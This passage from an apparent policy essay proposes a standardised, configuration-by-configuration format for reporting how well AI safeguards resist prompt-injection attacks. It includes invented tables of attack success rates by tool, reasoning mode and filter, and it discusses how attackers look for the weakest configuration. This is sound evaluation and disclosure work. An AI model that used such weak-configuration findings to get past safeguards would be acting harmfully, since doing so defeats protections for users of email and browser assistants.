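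All of this also applies to safeguards. The rule about comparison groups would keep companies from presenting a main effect as a simple effect, and the rule about interactions would keep them from omitting an interaction that wasn't statistically significant.

Safeguard reports also need some things that trial reports don't. A hosted model, unlike a drug, may change after it is tested. Attackers also look for the weakest configuration, a problem that drug trials don't have. And a deployed system has far more configurations than a trial has treatment combinations, too many for anyone to test, so readers need to know which ones the company left out.

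### A proposed report

This report proposes the format below, which combines the CONSORT rules with those additions. The example uses an invented filter that deletes suspicious instructions from emails and web pages before an AI assistant reads them.

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Exact configuration | Model release of 4 May; system prompt version 12; filter version 3 at threshold 0.5; email, browsing and payment tools; temperature 0.7; a person approves every payment; no fallback model; tests run on 10–14 May |
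| Tested cells | Email and browser, each with reasoning off and on, and filter off and on (8 cells) |
| Untested cells | Voice (4 cells); any language except English; payments without approval |
| Sample | 400 attacks and 400 legitimate tasks per cell |
| Interactions chosen in advance | Filter reduces attacks by 5 points more in email than in the browser (0 to 10); by 1 point more with reasoning off than on (−4 to 6) |
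| Worst supported cell | Browser, reasoning off: 25% of attacks succeed with the filter on (21 to 29) |
| Assumed deployment mix | Of all attacks, 50% on email without reasoning, 20% on email with it, 20% on the browser without it, 10% on the browser with it |
| Average under that mix | Filter reduces attack success by 13 points (10 to 16), leaving about 8% |
| Retest when | The model, filter, system prompt or default reasoning mode changes; the assistant gets a new tool; an untested cell exceeds 5% of use; or a monthly check of 100 attacks finds a clear rise |

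The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. The "worst supported cell" is the weakest configuration with enough evidence behind it, and the 25% comes from a retest on 400 new attacks, for the reasons given in the discussion of worst cases. A second table gives the results in every cell:

| Configuration (invented data) | Attack success, filter off → on | Reduction in points (95% interval) | False refusals, off → on | Tasks completed, off → on |
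|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, reasoning off | 20% → 4% | 16 (12 to 20) | 1% → 2% | 90% → 89% |
| Email, reasoning on | 14% → 2% | 12 (8 to 16) | 1% → 2% | 94% → 93% |
| Browser, reasoning off | 30% → 22% | 8 (2 to 14) | 2% → 11% | 70% → 61% |
| Browser, reasoning on | 20% → 10% | 10 (5 to 15) | 2% → 8% | 82% → 76% |

A company could truthfully advertise any of three figures from this table. The filter reduces attack success by 16 points in its best configuration, by 11.5 points on average across the four configurations, and by 13 points under the assumed mix. The format allows the company to use any of them as a headline, as long as it identifies the comparison and includes the full table.

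The cell results also show which mitigation an operator should turn on first, which none of those averages do. In the browser with reasoning off, the filter stops 8 in every 100 attacks but causes 9 in every 100 legitimate tasks to fail. Turning on reasoning instead of the filter gives about the same attack success rate (20% rather than 22%) and completes far more tasks (82% rather than 61%). An operator who can afford the extra computing should turn on reasoning first, then decide whether to add the filter, which would cut attack success by another 10 points and task completion by 6.

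The interaction between the filter and the product is uncertain (its interval runs from about 0 to 10 points), but the company should still publish it, as medical researchers should under the CONSORT guidelines. The intervals in the example are calculated as if all runs were independent. A company that used the same attacks with the filter off and on could usually report narrower intervals.

The retest conditions are based on past failures. A changed default setting spoiled Gray Swan's comparison, and a fallback model changed Opus 5's results between July and September. A company also needs somewhere to publish new results without waiting for its next model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists addenda and updates to earlier system cards, including an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Luna, and companies could publish retests the same way.

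### Does it cost too much?

No company can fill in every cell for a system with ten or more factors, and the format doesn't require it. A fractional design can cover many factors with a modest number of cells, and listing the untested cells takes almost no effort.

Companies could also fill some of the missing cells by spreading their existing runs differently. Gray Swan's coding test used 8,000 attempts in each cell, 200 for each of 40 scenarios. Like reused prompts, repeated attempts at one scenario add little new information about the average. If outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, cutting the attempts from 200 to 50 makes the standard error only 6% larger, and the same total number of attempts then covers four cells instead of one. However, the test would no longer show what an attacker could do with 200 attempts, so the company should keep the full number in one or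 two important cells.

Filling in the two missing cells of the Opus 5 browser test, which has 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each, would take 2,580 more runs in one reasoning mode. That is a small expense for a company that trains frontier models. But Anthropic couldn't reasonably ask the human experts at Trajectory Labs to repeat 74 hours of testing in every configuration. Results from human experts will therefore usually cover a single cell, and the report should specify which one.

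### Secrets and attackers

A full report could reveal system prompts, classifier thresholds and details of other companies' products. Attackers could also use it to find weak configurations. In the example, they would learn that one attack in four succeeds in the browser with reasoning off.

Publishing weak configurations does risk helping attackers, but secrecy protects less than it might seem to, because anyone with an account can try attacks on a public product and find its weak configurations. Anthropic has published that the successful coding attacks on Fable 5.1 went through the fallback model, which is about as specific as any cell in the proposed table. Secrecy also harms the operators who choose the products and reasoning modes, because they can't avoid a weak combination they haven't been told about.

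A reasonable compromise is to publish different amounts for different readers:

- **The public** would get the list of tested and untested cells, the average under the stated mix, the false refusals and completion rates, and a ceiling for the worst cell. In the example, the ceiling would be 29%, without the name of the cell until the company had repaired it.
- **Business customers** would get the results for the configurations they can choose, under a confidentiality agreement.
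- **Auditors** would get everything, including the attacks, the prompts and the raw outputs.

Bowen and colleagues suggest a similar division, with mandatory disclosure to approved government bodies and a minimum standard for public reports. The auditors should also choose a few cells to run themselves, including some listed as untested. Otherwise a company could leave its weakest configurations untested and still publish a table that looks honest.

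### What the law asks for

Anthropic says its compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Neither requires a crossed test of safeguards.

The California law requires large developers to publish a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. It doesn't specify which configurations those assessments must cover, and most of the harms in the example, such as a hijacked email assistant, would fall outside its definition of catastrophe. Its redaction rules do offer a model for handling secrets. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and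 keep the unredacted version for five years.

The EU code comes closer to reporting by configuration. Companies that sign it send the European AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, including how the versions they offer differ in their safeguards and risks. This covers differences like the one between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Under the code, new tools or more computing at run time can also be reasons to update the report, much like the retest conditions in the example. However, a company could satisfy the code by assessing each version separately, without running the cells that would show which safeguard made the difference.
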